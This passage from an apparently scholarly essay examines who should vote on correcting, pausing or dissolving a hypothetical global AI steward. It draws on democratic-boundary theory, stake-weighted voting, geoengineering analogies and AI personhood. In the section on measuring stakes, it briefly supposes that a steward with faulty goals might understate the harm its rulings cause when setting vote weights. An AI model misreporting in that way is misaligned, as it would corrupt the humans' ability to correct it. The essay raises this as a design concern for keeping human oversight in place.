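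### Andrić's argument from the meaning of democracy

Abizadeh starts from the autonomy of individuals. In Bowman's volume, Andrić starts instead from a platitude about democracy, that it is a form of self-government. Let *A* be the group that decides and *B* the group that it governs. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. *A* should be entitled to govern *B* if and only if this is self-government, which means that the two groups have exactly the same members. For every person *i*, *i* ∈ *A* if and only if *i* ∈ *B*.
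2. Self-government of the democratic kind takes the form of democratic decisions. *A* should therefore be entitled to make democratic decisions over *B* on the same condition.
3. Democratic decision-making gives every member of the deciding group equal rights to take part.
4. So a person should be entitled to take part in a decision if and only if she belongs to *B*, the group over whom it is made.

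To govern people is to bind or coerce them, so *B* contains the people who are subject to the decision. Andrić admits that the same steps would support the all-affected principle if they began from a group's right to "determine its own affairs" and counted all its interests as its affairs. He looks for a reason to start from governing instead in four cases. In the first, a state subsidises its timber industry when its neighbour's economy needs it to subsidise metal. In the second, it demolishes an old church, holy to the neighbour's citizens, to build housing. In the third, it goes to war with the neighbour. In the fourth, it builds heavy industry where the wind will blow the smoke across the border.

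Andrić's principle implies that the state may decide about the subsidy and the church by itself, and he accepts this. The war and the smoke look like counterexamples, since the neighbours surely have a complaint. Andrić replies that if the neighbours could vote but the larger state outvoted them, the war would still be wrong, so their exclusion cannot be what makes it wrong.

This reply shows only that a vote would not have made the war right. Leaving the neighbours out might still have been a further wrong. The same reasoning would count against Andrić's own principle. Suppose a majority imposes an unjust curfew on a minority that has no vote. The curfew would be just as unjust if the minority had voted and lost, yet Andrić would surely want them to have the vote.

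Andrić has a better answer to an objection from Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen. They argue that a large group would still govern itself if it left out one person, so self-government cannot explain why that person must be included. Andrić replies that leaving her out destroys self-government if it must be complete, and reduces it if it comes in degrees. Either way she has a claim to be included, and so do the billions of people outside the nine key states.

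Andrić ends by asking whether being subject means being coerced, being bound, or something else, and he leaves the question open. This is the largest gap in his argument. Until someone answers it, the argument establishes at most that the people who decide and the people they govern should be the same. It doesn't identify the governed, which is most of the problem in deciding who should have a say in correcting a steward.

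### Beckman on what counts as law

Theorists who define subjection as being under the law usually mean the law of a state. Beckman, also writing in Bowman's volume, compares three conceptions of law to test this assumption.

One view is that law is the coercive order of a state. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that laws are a sovereign's commands, backed by threats. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this makes the state a highway robber on a larger scale. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought the purpose of law is to regulate when officials may use coercion. Beckman rejects both Austin's and Kelsen's accounts, because some legal duties carry no sanction, and some laws, such as those on marriage, give people powers instead of threatening them.

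Another is law as an *institutionalised normative system*. Such a system needs rules of conduct, rules for making and changing them, and someone with authority to settle what they require. States have such systems, but so do sports clubs, companies and perhaps pirate crews.

The broadest conception includes social norms such as table manners. Beckman excludes these because democracy is a way of making collective decisions, and nobody decides what good manners are. If the guests at a dinner party set up a procedure for choosing their table manners and let someone settle disputes, the all-subjected principle would begin to apply to them.

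Beckman's preferred account of law, as an institutionalised system, fits a steward well because a steward need not be a state. A steward has law in his sense if it has water rules, a procedure by which the key states can change them, and a body that settles disputes. The people under that law then have a presumptive claim to a say, though Beckman allows that other considerations may defeat it.

But on Beckman's account, people under an arbitrary ruler would lose their claim to a say just when they most needed it. He denies that instructions somebody simply declares are law, so a steward that gave whatever orders it liked, with no rules for making rules, would have no law for anyone to be subject to. He does allow that people may insist on creating a procedure where none exists. That seems right, but their reason can't be that they are already subject to law in his sense.

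### Goodin and Arrhenius on subjection as a way of being affected

In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties with even the most credible account of being subject to law. They conclude that it might be best to treat the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. On this view, being bound by a law is one way of being affected by it. Their earlier paper in Bowman's volume discusses the difficulties in detail and reaches much the same conclusion.

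One difficulty is that a law can be read as binding very few people or nearly everyone. British law forbids people to drive with an unbelted child under fourteen in the front seat. On a *narrow* reading, it binds only people in Britain who drive with such a child in front. On a *wide* reading, it requires everyone in the world to belt the child if they ever drive with one in Britain. The narrow reading would take the vote away from most Britons, and the wide reading would give it to all foreigners. On a *mixed* reading, the law binds everyone within the state's jurisdiction, including those who never drive, and no one outside it. This reading comes closest to existing electorates.

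The mixed reading no longer gives a middle answer for a global steward, because the steward's jurisdiction covers the whole world. A quota for one river binds either just the people who draw water from it or all eight billion people, since any of them would have to follow it if they drew water there.

The narrow reading can also give votes to the wrong people. A law on river pollution binds the owners of factories that might pollute, so they would vote on it, while the people who drink the water would not. Goodin and Arrhenius call this a serious embarrassment for the principle. The wide reading lets people who drink the water vote, but for the odd reason that they too might one day open a factory.

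Miller suggested giving a vote to people who are subject to a significant proportion of a state's laws. Goodin and Arrhenius reply that counting laws won't work, because a legislature could impose the same duties through one statute or twenty. They argue that the laws' importance to the people under them matters instead, and that this depends on how the laws *affect* those people. Valentini argues similarly in *Who Should Decide?*. British and American law both forbid her to steal on their territory, and she is subject to both prohibitions all the time. When she lived in Britain, the British prohibition differed mainly in being more likely to matter to her.

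They also point to decisions such as going to war, leaving a treaty or declaring an emergency. These decisions enact no law that binds people, but people should have democratic control over them for the same reasons that they should control legislation.

Goodin and Arrhenius's case is weakest where it measures the principle against existing practice. They chose this standard because the principle's supporters had claimed to be realistic, but there is no existing practice for governing a superintelligence. A supporter who cares about autonomy can give up the claim to realism and accept a larger electorate. Treating subjection as a kind of affectedness also doesn't settle how much it should count. They allow that being bound may be a morally special way of being affected. If the farmer and the rice shopper lose the same amount of money, the farmer might still have the stronger claim, because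 the steward also gives the farmer orders.

### Four kinds of steward

None of these writers applies the senses of subjection to an AI steward, so the following table extrapolates from definitions written mainly for states. It shows whom each sense would include under four ways of exercising power.

| The steward | Coercion sense | Command sense | Legal-system sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only advises | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
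| Issues and enforces rules | Everyone whom it threatens or stands ready to stop | Everyone to whom a rule applies | Everyone on Earth |
| Shapes prices and surroundings | Perhaps those whom it physically blocks | Nobody | Nobody, unless its powers come from a law that binds them |
| Bargains with governments | Those whom it threatens, if it threatens anyone | Governments, if their agreements let it give them orders | Governments that accept its terms as law |

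A system that only advises is barely a steward, since its decisions bind nobody. If every government turned its advice into law, people would be subject to their own governments, which would have to answer for those laws. That accountability helps the citizen of a keyless democracy, who can vote his government out, but not the woman in a keyless autocracy, who could only obey.

The steward that shapes prices and surroundings is the hardest case for the principle. Suppose it never forbids the farmer to draw water, but raises the price until she can't afford any, or redesigns the canals so that none reaches her field. She may lose as much as she would under a quota, but the steward hasn't ordered or threatened her. The coercion sense might include part of this. Abizadeh counts restricting the space in which a person can move as physical force, and in a note he allows that other "preemptive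 techniques" may be coercive too. A fence around the canal would probably count, but calling a high price coercive would be a stretch.

Abizadeh's argument is based on autonomy, which protects people from more than the word "subjected" covers. As James explains, the account of autonomy that Abizadeh uses requires independence from manipulation as well as coercion. A steward that arranged people's surroundings to determine what they chose would violate that independence without issuing any commands. A supporter of the principle could widen the definition of subjection to include manipulation, but would then have to distinguish manipulation from every other influence on people's choices. The all-affected principle has a similar problem, because its supporters must say which effects count.

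The steward that bargains mostly deals with governments. If a government agrees to close a dam in exchange for medicines, its citizens are subject to the national law that closes the dam, while the steward is only a party to the deal. But bargaining can turn into coercion. In American contract law, a person can void a contract if an improper threat left her no reasonable alternative to signing. A government whose patients will die unless it accepts the steward's terms is in a similar position, and the patients are too, through the government.

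### Rulings and corrections

Even if a steward does issue commands, being subject to its rulings differs from being subject to the key states' decision to correct it. The steward coerces the farmer when it closes the gate, but when the key states vote to change the water rule, they give an order to the steward and neither command nor threaten the farmer. Taken literally, the all-subjected principle might imply that only the AI is subject to a correction.

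The writers do not consider this case, but some of their arguments help with it. Ordinary legislation often has the same two layers. On Kelsen's account, as Beckman describes it, laws are instructions to officials about when to use coercion, and the public is subject to what the officials then do. Nobody concludes from this that only police officers and judges should vote on the criminal law. Abizadeh's distinction between making a law and applying it also fits this case. The key states make law when they change the water rule, and the steward applies it when it closes a gate. If the steward reliably does what the states tell it, the farmer has as good a claim to a say in the correction as a citizen has to a say in a statute that the police will enforce against her.

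This reasoning covers corrections that put a new rule in place, such as (a) and (b), but not yet a pause or a dissolution. Goodin and Arrhenius formulate the principle in terms of who *would* be subject to a law if it passed. If a dissolution passes, nobody is subject to the steward any more, so it seems that nobody should vote on it. The repeal of any law raises the same problem. Saudi Arabia used to forbid women to drive. If it had held a referendum on repealing the ban, women would surely have had a claim to vote, even though the repeal would free them from it.

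The solution is to consider both possible outcomes, as Arrhenius does with the all-affected principle. Saudi women would have had a claim because a failed repeal would have left them under the ban. Likewise, everyone would remain under the steward's rules if a proposal to pause or dissolve it failed, so everyone has standing in that decision.

The key states might also leave a bad rule in place by never holding a vote. Then there would be no decision for anyone to be subject to. A broader version of the principle handles this case better. In 1979 Dahl proposed that every person "subject to a government and its laws" has a right to belong to the demos. This right doesn't depend on any particular vote. If the steward and the key states together form one government, as a legislature and its officials do, the farmer belongs to its demos even while the key states do nothing.

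### The two principles compared

In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Goodin imagines a country sealed off from the world, rather like Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived. Its government neither affects nor binds anyone abroad, so both principles would give votes to everyone in the country and to nobody else. Globalisation enlarges the electorate under both principles, because states now affect distant people and claim to bind some of them. Many states, for example, claim the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, even abroad.

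A global steward with a broad remit would have no foreigners, much like sealed-off Japan, so both principles would include everyone in its overall demos. They differ on who should have a say in particular decisions, as the next table shows for a steward that issues and enforces rules.

| Decision | People with a stake between the options | People whom the rules directly bind | People under the steward's legal system |
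|---|---|---|---|
| (a) River quota | Those who live off the river and, slightly, those who buy its crops | Farmers, utilities and others who draw water | Everyone |
| (b) Medicine rule | Everyone who might need a rationed drug | Doctors, pharmacists and drug makers | Everyone |
| (c) Pause | Everyone | Everyone whom a suspended rule would otherwise bind | Everyone |
| (d) Dissolution | Everyone, including people not yet born | Everyone whom a rule binds now or would bind later | Everyone, including people not yet born |

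The difference is clearest in the medicine rule, which requires pharmacists to give scarce drugs to some patients before others but may require nothing of the patients. If only the people the rule directly binds had a say, pharmacists would vote on who gets the drugs and patients would not. The all-affected principle gives patients a claim to a say because their lives depend on the result. In the river basin, it also includes a fishing village in the delta that draws no water but will lose its fish if the farmers take too much.

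The legal-system sense includes the patients and the fishing village, but only by including everyone in every decision. Somebody on another continent would have the same claim to a say in the river quota as the people who drink from the river.

The all-subjected principle is more useful than the all-affected principle to the stateless man beside the river. If he draws water, the quota binds him whether or not any country recognises him as a citizen. He can show this by pointing to the rule, whereas under the all-affected principle he might have to prove how much the quota will harm him.

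For the pause and the dissolution, the two principles include nearly the same people for different reasons, but they can still differ on how strong each person's claim is. A patient who needs a drug this month has more at stake in a pause than a healthy twenty-year-old, yet both are equally subject to the steward's law.

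## When a correction touches some people more than others

Equal votes would not reflect differences like the one between the patient and the healthy twenty-year-old. There are two main ways to avoid this. One is to give more say to people with more at stake. The other is to divide up the decisions, so that the people who live off a river decide about it but have no special power over anything else.

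### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects her interests, which include much more than money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not entitle her to more power.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, like the all-affected principle, gives no power to people with nothing at stake, but it also weights each vote by the voter's stake. It supports equal votes when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is usually true of national elections. They add that every election already weights votes unequally, because outsiders get a weight of zero.

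One argument for giving more say to people with more at stake starts from equal respect, the usual reason for equal votes. By this reasoning, equal respect supports equal votes only if people have similar stakes. Otherwise, equal votes leave those with a lot to lose at the mercy of people who are barely affected. Another argument is that people control more of their own lives if they have the most power over the decisions that matter most to them.

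They also argue from results. Suppose a correction to the steward's water rule lowers the wellbeing of ten people by 20 units each and raises the wellbeing of ninety people by 1 unit each.

| Group | Effect on each person | Total effect | Equal votes | Votes in proportion to stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people who lose | −20 | −200 | 10 against | 200 against |
| 90 people who gain | +1 | +90 | 90 for | 90 for |

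The correction passes by 90 to 10 if everyone has an equal vote, and it leaves the hundred people 110 units worse off in total. If votes are weighted by stake, it fails by 200 to 90.

This works in general. Let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be how well person *i* does under option *x*, and give her a weight of |*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)| in a vote between *x* and *y*. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winning margin equals the difference between the two options' total wellbeing, so the option with the larger total wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a version that first adjusts each person's wellbeing so that a given gain counts for more if she is badly off.

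Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even someone who knew the stakes this well would still need a vote, because stakes measure how much a decision matters to someone, not which outcome she wants. An official may know that a new quota matters about twenty times as much to people beside the river as to people in the hills, without knowing whether the river people want it.

Angell and Huseby defend a similar rule, in which a person's share of the votes on a decision equals her share of the total stakes. In the worked vote, each of the ten would have about 6.9 per cent of the votes and each of the ninety about 0.3 per cent. Angell and Huseby support the rule with a case in which three people face three decisions, and each person cares a great deal about one and very little about the others. For example, suppose there are three proposed corrections, and each would benefit a different river basin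 by 10 units and harm each of the other two by 1 unit. With equal votes for each basin, all three corrections fail by two to one. With weighted votes, all three pass by ten to two, and every basin ends up 8 units better off.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give extra weight to the badly off. Angell and Huseby object that someone a decision barely affects could then have more votes than someone whose life depends on it, merely because the first person is slightly worse off than justice requires. This seems to misread the proposal, in which the weight still depends on how much the decision changes a person's life. Suppose a person's stake is the change in the square root of their wellbeing. Someone who would fall from 100 to 81 has a stake of 1, while a much worse-off person who would fall from 25 to 24 has a stake of about 0.1. Angell and Huseby's stronger objection is that people disagree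 about what justice requires, and whoever chooses how to adjust wellbeing settles that dispute before anyone has voted.

### Measuring stakes

Somebody has to measure the stakes, and Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find this very difficult and have to intrude on people's privacy. A steward would probably have the best data on who depends on which river or drug. But if it supplied the weights, it would be deciding how much each vote on its own correction counted. If its goals were faulty, it might understate how much its rulings harmed people. Humans would therefore need to measure the stakes themselves, or at least be able to check the steward's figures.

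Some stakes may not fit on a single scale. One village might lose a tenth of its income, and another a stretch of river it holds sacred. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) suggests that treating such groups separately may be more honest than forcing their losses into one number. It also recommends checking whether the result would change under other plausible scales.

But the measurements may not need to be very accurate. In the worked vote, any estimate above 9 units for each of the ten gives the same result as the true figure of 20. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, prove a more general result about how large the ratio of total wellbeing under the best option to total wellbeing under the winner can get in the worst case. Without information about stakes, the ratio has no limit under any voting rule that does not use chance. If votes are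 weighted by stake and the option with the most first-choice votes wins, the ratio is at most the number of options, and errors in the estimates raise this limit only in proportion to their size. The choice of rule also matters, because they find that most other voting rules that do not use chance gain nothing from knowing the stakes.

People could also lie about how much they have at stake. If officials relied on what people reported, the ninety would need to claim only 3 units each to win by 270 to 200. The ten would then claim more, and so on. If everyone ended up claiming the maximum, every vote would count equally again.

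Flanigan and colleagues discuss a way to discourage exaggeration by giving each voter a limited budget of voting power to divide among several elections. Under some strong assumptions about voting behaviour, people divide it in proportion to how much each election matters to them. This works well only if everyone has about the same amount at stake overall. A farmer who depends on both the river and a scarce drug would have to split her budget between water and medicine, while her healthy neighbour could use all of his on water, so her illness would leave her with less say over the river than he has.

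### Equal status and large crowds

Weighted votes might also insult the people whose votes count for less. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny object that unequal votes create unequal relations between citizens. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people whose votes have different weights can still relate to each other as equals, and that unequal votes are sometimes more just.

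Whether unequal votes are insulting probably depends on the reason for the weights. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, which ranks citizens by how good their judgement is supposed to be. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme. Weighting votes by stakes doesn't rank people's judgement, and the weights change with each decision, so the farmer has more votes on water and the patient has more on medicines. If the same people had more votes in every decision, the weights would start to look like a ranking.

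*Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts* (Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell, 2011) gives a little evidence on how people react. In one experiment, 30 students in Stockholm voted on ten local issues, both with one vote per issue and with votes they could move from one issue to another. They rated the methods about equally just and satisfying. In another, 102 students in Latvia judged ways of voting on an imaginary building project, and thought better of stake-based votes when they knew more about the stakes. These small student samples are weak evidence of how people would react to a vote on who gets medicine, and Flanigan and colleagues accept that extra votes for one group may often be impossible to justify to the public.

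In *Having enough of a say*, Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) discuss the view that everyone should have enough of a say, whether or not it is equal. On that view, weighted votes might be acceptable as long as nobody's influence fell below some minimum.

A more serious problem for a global steward is that very small stakes add up. Suppose a correction would dry up a river basin, and the 50 million people there would lose 20 units each, or one billion in total. If five billion people elsewhere each gained a quarter of a unit, perhaps through slightly cheaper food, their stakes would total 1.25 billion, and the correction would pass even with perfectly weighted votes. *The Axiom of Consent* notes that weighting votes does not replace *side constraints*, which are limits on what a decision may do to people however many benefit. A right to drinking water would be one such limit, and in a global electorate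 these limits may matter more than the weights.

### Whether everyone has an equal stake in dissolution

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes on the basic questions of how a society is organised, because they think everyone's stakes in them are comparable. Whether to dissolve the steward looks like such a question. The answer determines who will govern everyone from then on, and nobody has a greater interest in self-government than anyone else. As with the medicine rule, people also can't predict how much a permanent change will matter to them, since a country that is wet now, for example, may later become dry.

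Still, ending the steward would affect some people immediately. A patient might die within weeks if her drug supply failed, and farmers could lose their water as soon as somebody upstream closed a dam. People in a rich country with its own reservoirs and drug factories might hardly notice for a year.

How much this matters depends on how unequal the stakes are. Suppose nobody has more than *r* times as much at stake as anyone else. If the winning side has at least *r* times as many voters as the losing side, it must also have at least as much at stake in total. So if *r* is 2, a two-thirds majority can never cause a net loss. If *r* is 20, as in the worked vote, the majority must exceed 95 per cent to rule out a net loss. But a high threshold can also block a dissolution that would do more good than harm.

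People's stakes in dissolving the steward are probably much closer to equal than their stakes in a river quota, because everyone has a large stake in dissolution. Much of the remaining inequality comes from how the steward's rule ends. A long notice period, with medicines in storage and a water treaty ready to take effect, would reduce that inequality. Everyone could have an equal vote on dissolution, while the people who depend most on the steward had a larger say over the notice period and the medicine stores.

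### Domain, constituency and scope

The ten people in the worked vote had votes, and still lost badly. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, warns that adding people to an electorate helps them only if it changes the outcome. The majority may outvote them just as before, or even harden its position in response. He thinks theorists have paid too much attention to who votes, and he distinguishes three variables:

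- **Domain** is where, and to whom, a body's decisions apply.
- **Constituency** is who may take part in making them.
- **Scope** is which issues the body may decide.

Oxford City Council, for example, decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services, and this limit on its scope isn't obviously undemocratic. Ideally, the three variables line up, so that a group decides matters that are properly its own, for an area where only its members live. If they don't, changing any of the three can help.

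The variables are badly mismatched for the nine key states. Their constituency is their own citizens, but their domain is the whole world and their scope is everything the steward does. They could enlarge the constituency by giving other people a say. They could shrink the domain by having the steward govern only their own countries, but then people elsewhere would lose its help, and a farmer downstream of a key state would still feel the effects of its water rules. Or they could narrow the scope by handing some decisions to other bodies.

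| Decision | Domain | Scope | Constituency that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) River quota | One basin | That river's water | Everyone who lives off the river, including in the delta |
| (b) Medicine rule | The world, if all countries share one supply | Who gets scarce drugs first | Everyone, though each region could rank its own patients |
| (c) Pause | The world, unless the steward can be paused in parts | Every ruling, for a time | Everyone |
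| (d) Dissolution | The world | Every ruling, permanently | Everyone |

Handing the river quota to a river council is an example of *subsidiarity*, the idea that the most local body able to handle a decision should make it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think proportionality supports this. Most of the stakes in a local matter are local, so weighted votes would give outsiders almost no power. A local electorate gets close to the same result without anyone having to measure each person's stake. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey also think proportionality calls for some kind of world government, because so many issues now have worldwide consequences.

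A river council could still repeat the vote in the worked example on a smaller scale. If upstream farmers outnumber the delta's fishing villagers by nine to one, they can vote to take the villages' water whenever they like. Miller's general remedy is a stable body that decides many issues, so that people who lose on one can win on another. He accepts that this fails if the same majority always wins, and in that case he would consider redrawing the boundaries. But the villages would still depend on the same river, so they might need extra votes or a veto over any quota that would drain the delta.

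The medicine rule can be only partly divided. As long as all countries draw on one supply, giving a dose to one patient leaves one fewer for everyone else. A worldwide decision could set each region's share, and each region could then decide which of its patients came first. The size of the shares would still be a global question, and probably the most bitterly disputed one.

Who has a claim to vote on a pause depends partly on how the steward is built. If it has a single off switch, anyone who wants to stop a bad water ruling must also stop the medicines. If people can pause one task in one place, the river council could suspend its own quota and leave everything else running. Only dissolving the steward has to be a single decision for the whole world, unless regions could leave it one at a time.

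Miller doubts that a global electorate is always the best answer. He argues that democracies work better if their members feel some solidarity with each other, and that rules that states negotiate among themselves may be legitimate without direct democratic control. His approach seems to favour giving the steward a narrow scope over creating a world electorate for a steward that does everything.

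### Solar geoengineering and opting out

Some decisions are hard to divide for physical reasons. Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Lin (2012), in *Geoengineering's Thermostat Dilemma*, compares it to a thermostat but warns that the comparison exaggerates how much control people would have. The whole world would share one thermostat, with little prospect of separate zones.

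Lin expects this to cause worse disputes than most environmental problems. Once governments recognised that the ozone layer was thinning, they quickly agreed to restore it, but reasonable people may never agree on the right temperature. He suggests that the regions most vulnerable to harm might get a veto over some projects. Such a veto would be a rough form of proportionality, since it would require only a judgement about which regions have the most to lose.

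In *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer point out that a patient can refuse to join a drug trial without stopping anyone else from joining, but nobody can stay out of a large climate experiment. Such an experiment would never happen if it needed everyone's consent, so they ask instead for the approval of an institution with a legitimate right to decide. They add that full deployment may need to meet stricter conditions because it is a longer and more serious commitment. By the same reasoning, permanently dissolving an AI steward should be harder to approve than briefly pausing it.

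Some critics conclude that geoengineering can't be democratic. Macnaghten and Szerszynski argued in 2013 that it has an "anti-democratic constitution", partly because communities could hardly opt out once it had started. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues reply in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2018) that no democracy lets people opt out of every policy they dislike. If a factory owner could opt out of a pollution law, the pollution would continue. A general right to opt out would give each person a veto over many, if not all, public policies. They argue that citizens should comply with a law if it was made democratically and basic rights are protected.

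Horton and colleagues seem right that democracy does not require a right to opt out. But their reply depends on people having had a democratic say in the law, and a farmer in a state without a key has had no say in the steward's water rules. They themselves think it would threaten democracy if one state or a handful of states deployed geoengineering against the wishes of the rest of the world. If nine key states changed the steward's rules for everyone over other countries' objections, they would be doing much the same thing.

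Opting out of a law is also different from leaving the country that made it. Horton and colleagues quote Rousseau, who held that people consent to a state's laws by living in its territory. They acknowledge that unhappy citizens may sometimes be able to move, but nobody could move away from a global steward. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat leaving and voting as two ways of putting pressure on those in charge. Because people under a global steward could not leave, they have a stronger claim to a vote.

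Some of the steward's rulings, like the setting on a shared thermostat, have to be the same for everyone. An arms treaty may collapse if one country is exempt, and so could a worldwide limit on AI development. Other rulings can differ from place to place. The steward could set different rules for each river, or guarantee a minimum flow at each border and let the people on either side divide the rest. Horton and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the American Clean Air Act, where the federal government sets air quality standards and the states carry them out. If the key states impose one water rule on the whole world, they do so by choice, and people elsewhere can fairly ask to opt out wherever that would harm nobody else.

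Stopping geoengineering or dissolving a steward could be dangerous. Lin describes a "termination problem" in which the planet would warm extremely fast if geoengineering suddenly stopped while greenhouse gases remained high. Later generations could adjust the geoengineering but could not safely stop it, perhaps for hundreds of years. People could become just as dependent on a steward if their water ministries closed and the engineers who knew how to run the dams retired. This dependence is easier to avoid, because countries could keep their water authorities staffed and trained while the steward was in charge. The poorest countries would find that hardest to afford, so their people might lose the most if the nine key states voted to dissolve the steward.

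## Children, animals and AI systems

So far, "everyone" has meant adult humans. But pausing the steward would also affect a six-year-old who needs a rationed drug, the fish in the river, and the steward itself. Taken literally, the all-affected principle gives each of them a claim to a say. It might even give one to a virus that would spread further if patients lost their medicines. The all-subjected principle could also extend beyond humans, since the software that runs a pumping station has to follow the water rule, as the farmers do.

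In Bowman's volume, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that both principles rest on unstated assumptions about which beings can belong to a demos. These assumptions act as two filters: a *patiency* filter, which admits only beings whose interests deserve political concern, and an *agency* filter, which admits only beings that can take part by acting or judging politically.

The all-affected principle needs the patiency filter because almost anything organised towards a goal has interests of a kind, including a tree that benefits from light or a chess program that a new regulation helps or hinders. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg find it most plausible to count only the interests of conscious beings, which excludes trees, viruses and chess programs but includes babies and many animals. The all-subjected principle needs the agency filter because, on most readings, a rule binds only those who could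 follow it. On these readings, a quota doesn't bind a river, even if it changes where the river flows.

They add that the usual reasons for holding each principle also require the other's filter. Supporters of the all-affected principle want people to have some control over what happens to them, and only an agent can exercise control. Supporters of the all-subjected principle want to protect freedom, which matters only to a being with the right sort of interests. Either principle would therefore exclude a machine that could suffer but not reason about politics, as well as one that reasoned well about politics but felt nothing.

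Requiring both patiency and the ability to take part seems right for a vote but too strict for other kinds of standing. Someone else can speak for a being that has interests but can't take part, so patiency alone could support a right to be heard.

### Children and animals

The six-year-old patient has as much at stake in the medicine rule as any adult, but she can't yet judge it. One way to exclude her is to narrow the patiency filter. Angell, for example, would count only people's interest in leading an autonomous life. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg object that if children and people with severe intellectual disabilities fail the patiency filter, politics can ignore their interests altogether. The agency filter is less harmful because it denies the girl a vote but still lets her illness count.

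Neither filter produces an age limit of exactly 18. Many sixteen-year-olds can follow an argument about water quotas, and some adults can't. Whoever writes the steward's electoral rules will have to choose the age limit.

Many animals are conscious but can't take part in politics, so they are in much the same position as the girl, except that they won't grow out of it. Some theorists would include them anyway. In *Realizing Interspecies Democracy* (Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon, 2026), Donaldson proposes formally involving animals in political institutions.

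Paaske and Martin (2026), in *Two Problems for the Political Inclusion of Animals*, think including animals in politics is harder than it looks. Their *Conflict Problem* is that animals' interests clash with ours and with each other's. Predators live by killing prey. Wind turbines kill animals now but help limit climate change, which would harm many more later. In a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, they point out that compromise and cost–benefit analysis are poorly suited to conflicts in which one side could die.

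Their *Numbers Problem* is that wild animals alone number in the trillions, even on conservative estimates. If two trillion animals had one vote each, eight billion humans would hold about 0.4 per cent of the total. Paaske and Martin assess four responses: discounting animals' interests, revising the principles of inclusion, giving different groups of animals different rights, and adding a second legislative chamber. They find serious drawbacks in all four. Discounting by intelligence, for instance, brings back the sort of hierarchy that equal consideration was meant to end. They conclude that people who believe in political equality for all sentient beings may have to accept both problems.

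There is another reason to hesitate. Fish can't cast votes, so two trillion votes for animals would really be two trillion votes for whoever appoints their representatives. If the nine key states made the appointments, including animals would give those states a permanent majority over the rest of humanity. (Arrhenius's proposal that "guardian angels" vote for people not yet born raises the same question of who appoints the angels.)

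A right to be heard avoids most of this, because one advocate can speak for a million fish as easily as for ten. Paaske and Martin warn that diluted forms of inclusion can become largely symbolic, as a hearing would be if nobody had to act on it. The hearing would matter more if the advocate could also force the key states to vote on a ruling that would drain the delta before it took effect.

### Could an AI system belong to the demos?

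In 2022, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg drew three conditions from the all-subjected principle and one from the all-affected principle. Both the technology and the law have changed since then.

On the simplest reading of the all-subjected principle, an AI system must have *legal personality* to qualify for a say, meaning that the law recognises it as a bearer of rights or duties. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg consider this a low bar, since legislatures can confer the status on almost anything. Infants have it, although they can't bring a case themselves, and so do some rivers in India and New Zealand. An AI system might get it indirectly, by taking complete control of a company.

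American legislators have since moved to deny AI systems legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws against AI personhood in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills of this kind in 12 states since 2022. According to *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, the early bills were largely a reaction to the movement for the rights of rivers and other natural objects rather than to AI.

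This suggests that legal personality is a poor test of who belongs to a demos. If it were the test, a legislature could change its own electorate by redefining "person", and a dictator could exclude his opponents the same way. Legal personality isn't enough for a vote either, since companies are legal persons and don't vote. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) treats voting as a right best withheld from fictional persons.

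A more demanding reading adds that the system must be able to *comply* with the law. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg cite a 2017 study of self-driving cars and Dutch traffic rules, which found that conflicting and vaguely worded laws made compliance difficult, but they expected later systems to manage it. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) suggest that this expectation has been partly met. They see strong evidence that language models can analyse norms well, but find the models "deeply inconstant" in acting on what they understand. A steward would have to act on norms much more consistently to govern at all.

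The hardest condition to meet under the all-subjected principle is the ability to recognise the law's authority as legitimate. People avoid stepping off tall buildings out of prudence rather than obedience, but following a law because it is the law means making a moral judgement. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg doubt that any AI system will ever make one.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are more optimistic. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person is anyone with two "moral powers": a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning the ability to form, revise and pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life. They think today's systems have neither power and won't develop them spontaneously, but that developers may soon be able to build systems with both.

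The all-affected principle makes consciousness a condition for having a say. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg concluded that the AI of their day didn't meet it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) reaches a slightly less firm conclusion, that current systems may matter morally, but only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some non-obvious way. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* describes an essay in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further. He argues that consciousness belongs to living things and not to computation, which would mean that a digital steward could never meet the condition.

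Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would drop the requirement that a being can feel. They hold that a being with both moral powers is a person whether or not it feels anything, and that a test for feeling would demand proof that humans can't provide either. It is hard to say what a being that feels nothing would lose by being left out. They would answer that it loses the chance to pursue the ends it has chosen, which they think is also what matters about human lives. This won't persuade people who think ends matter only because someone experiences the result.

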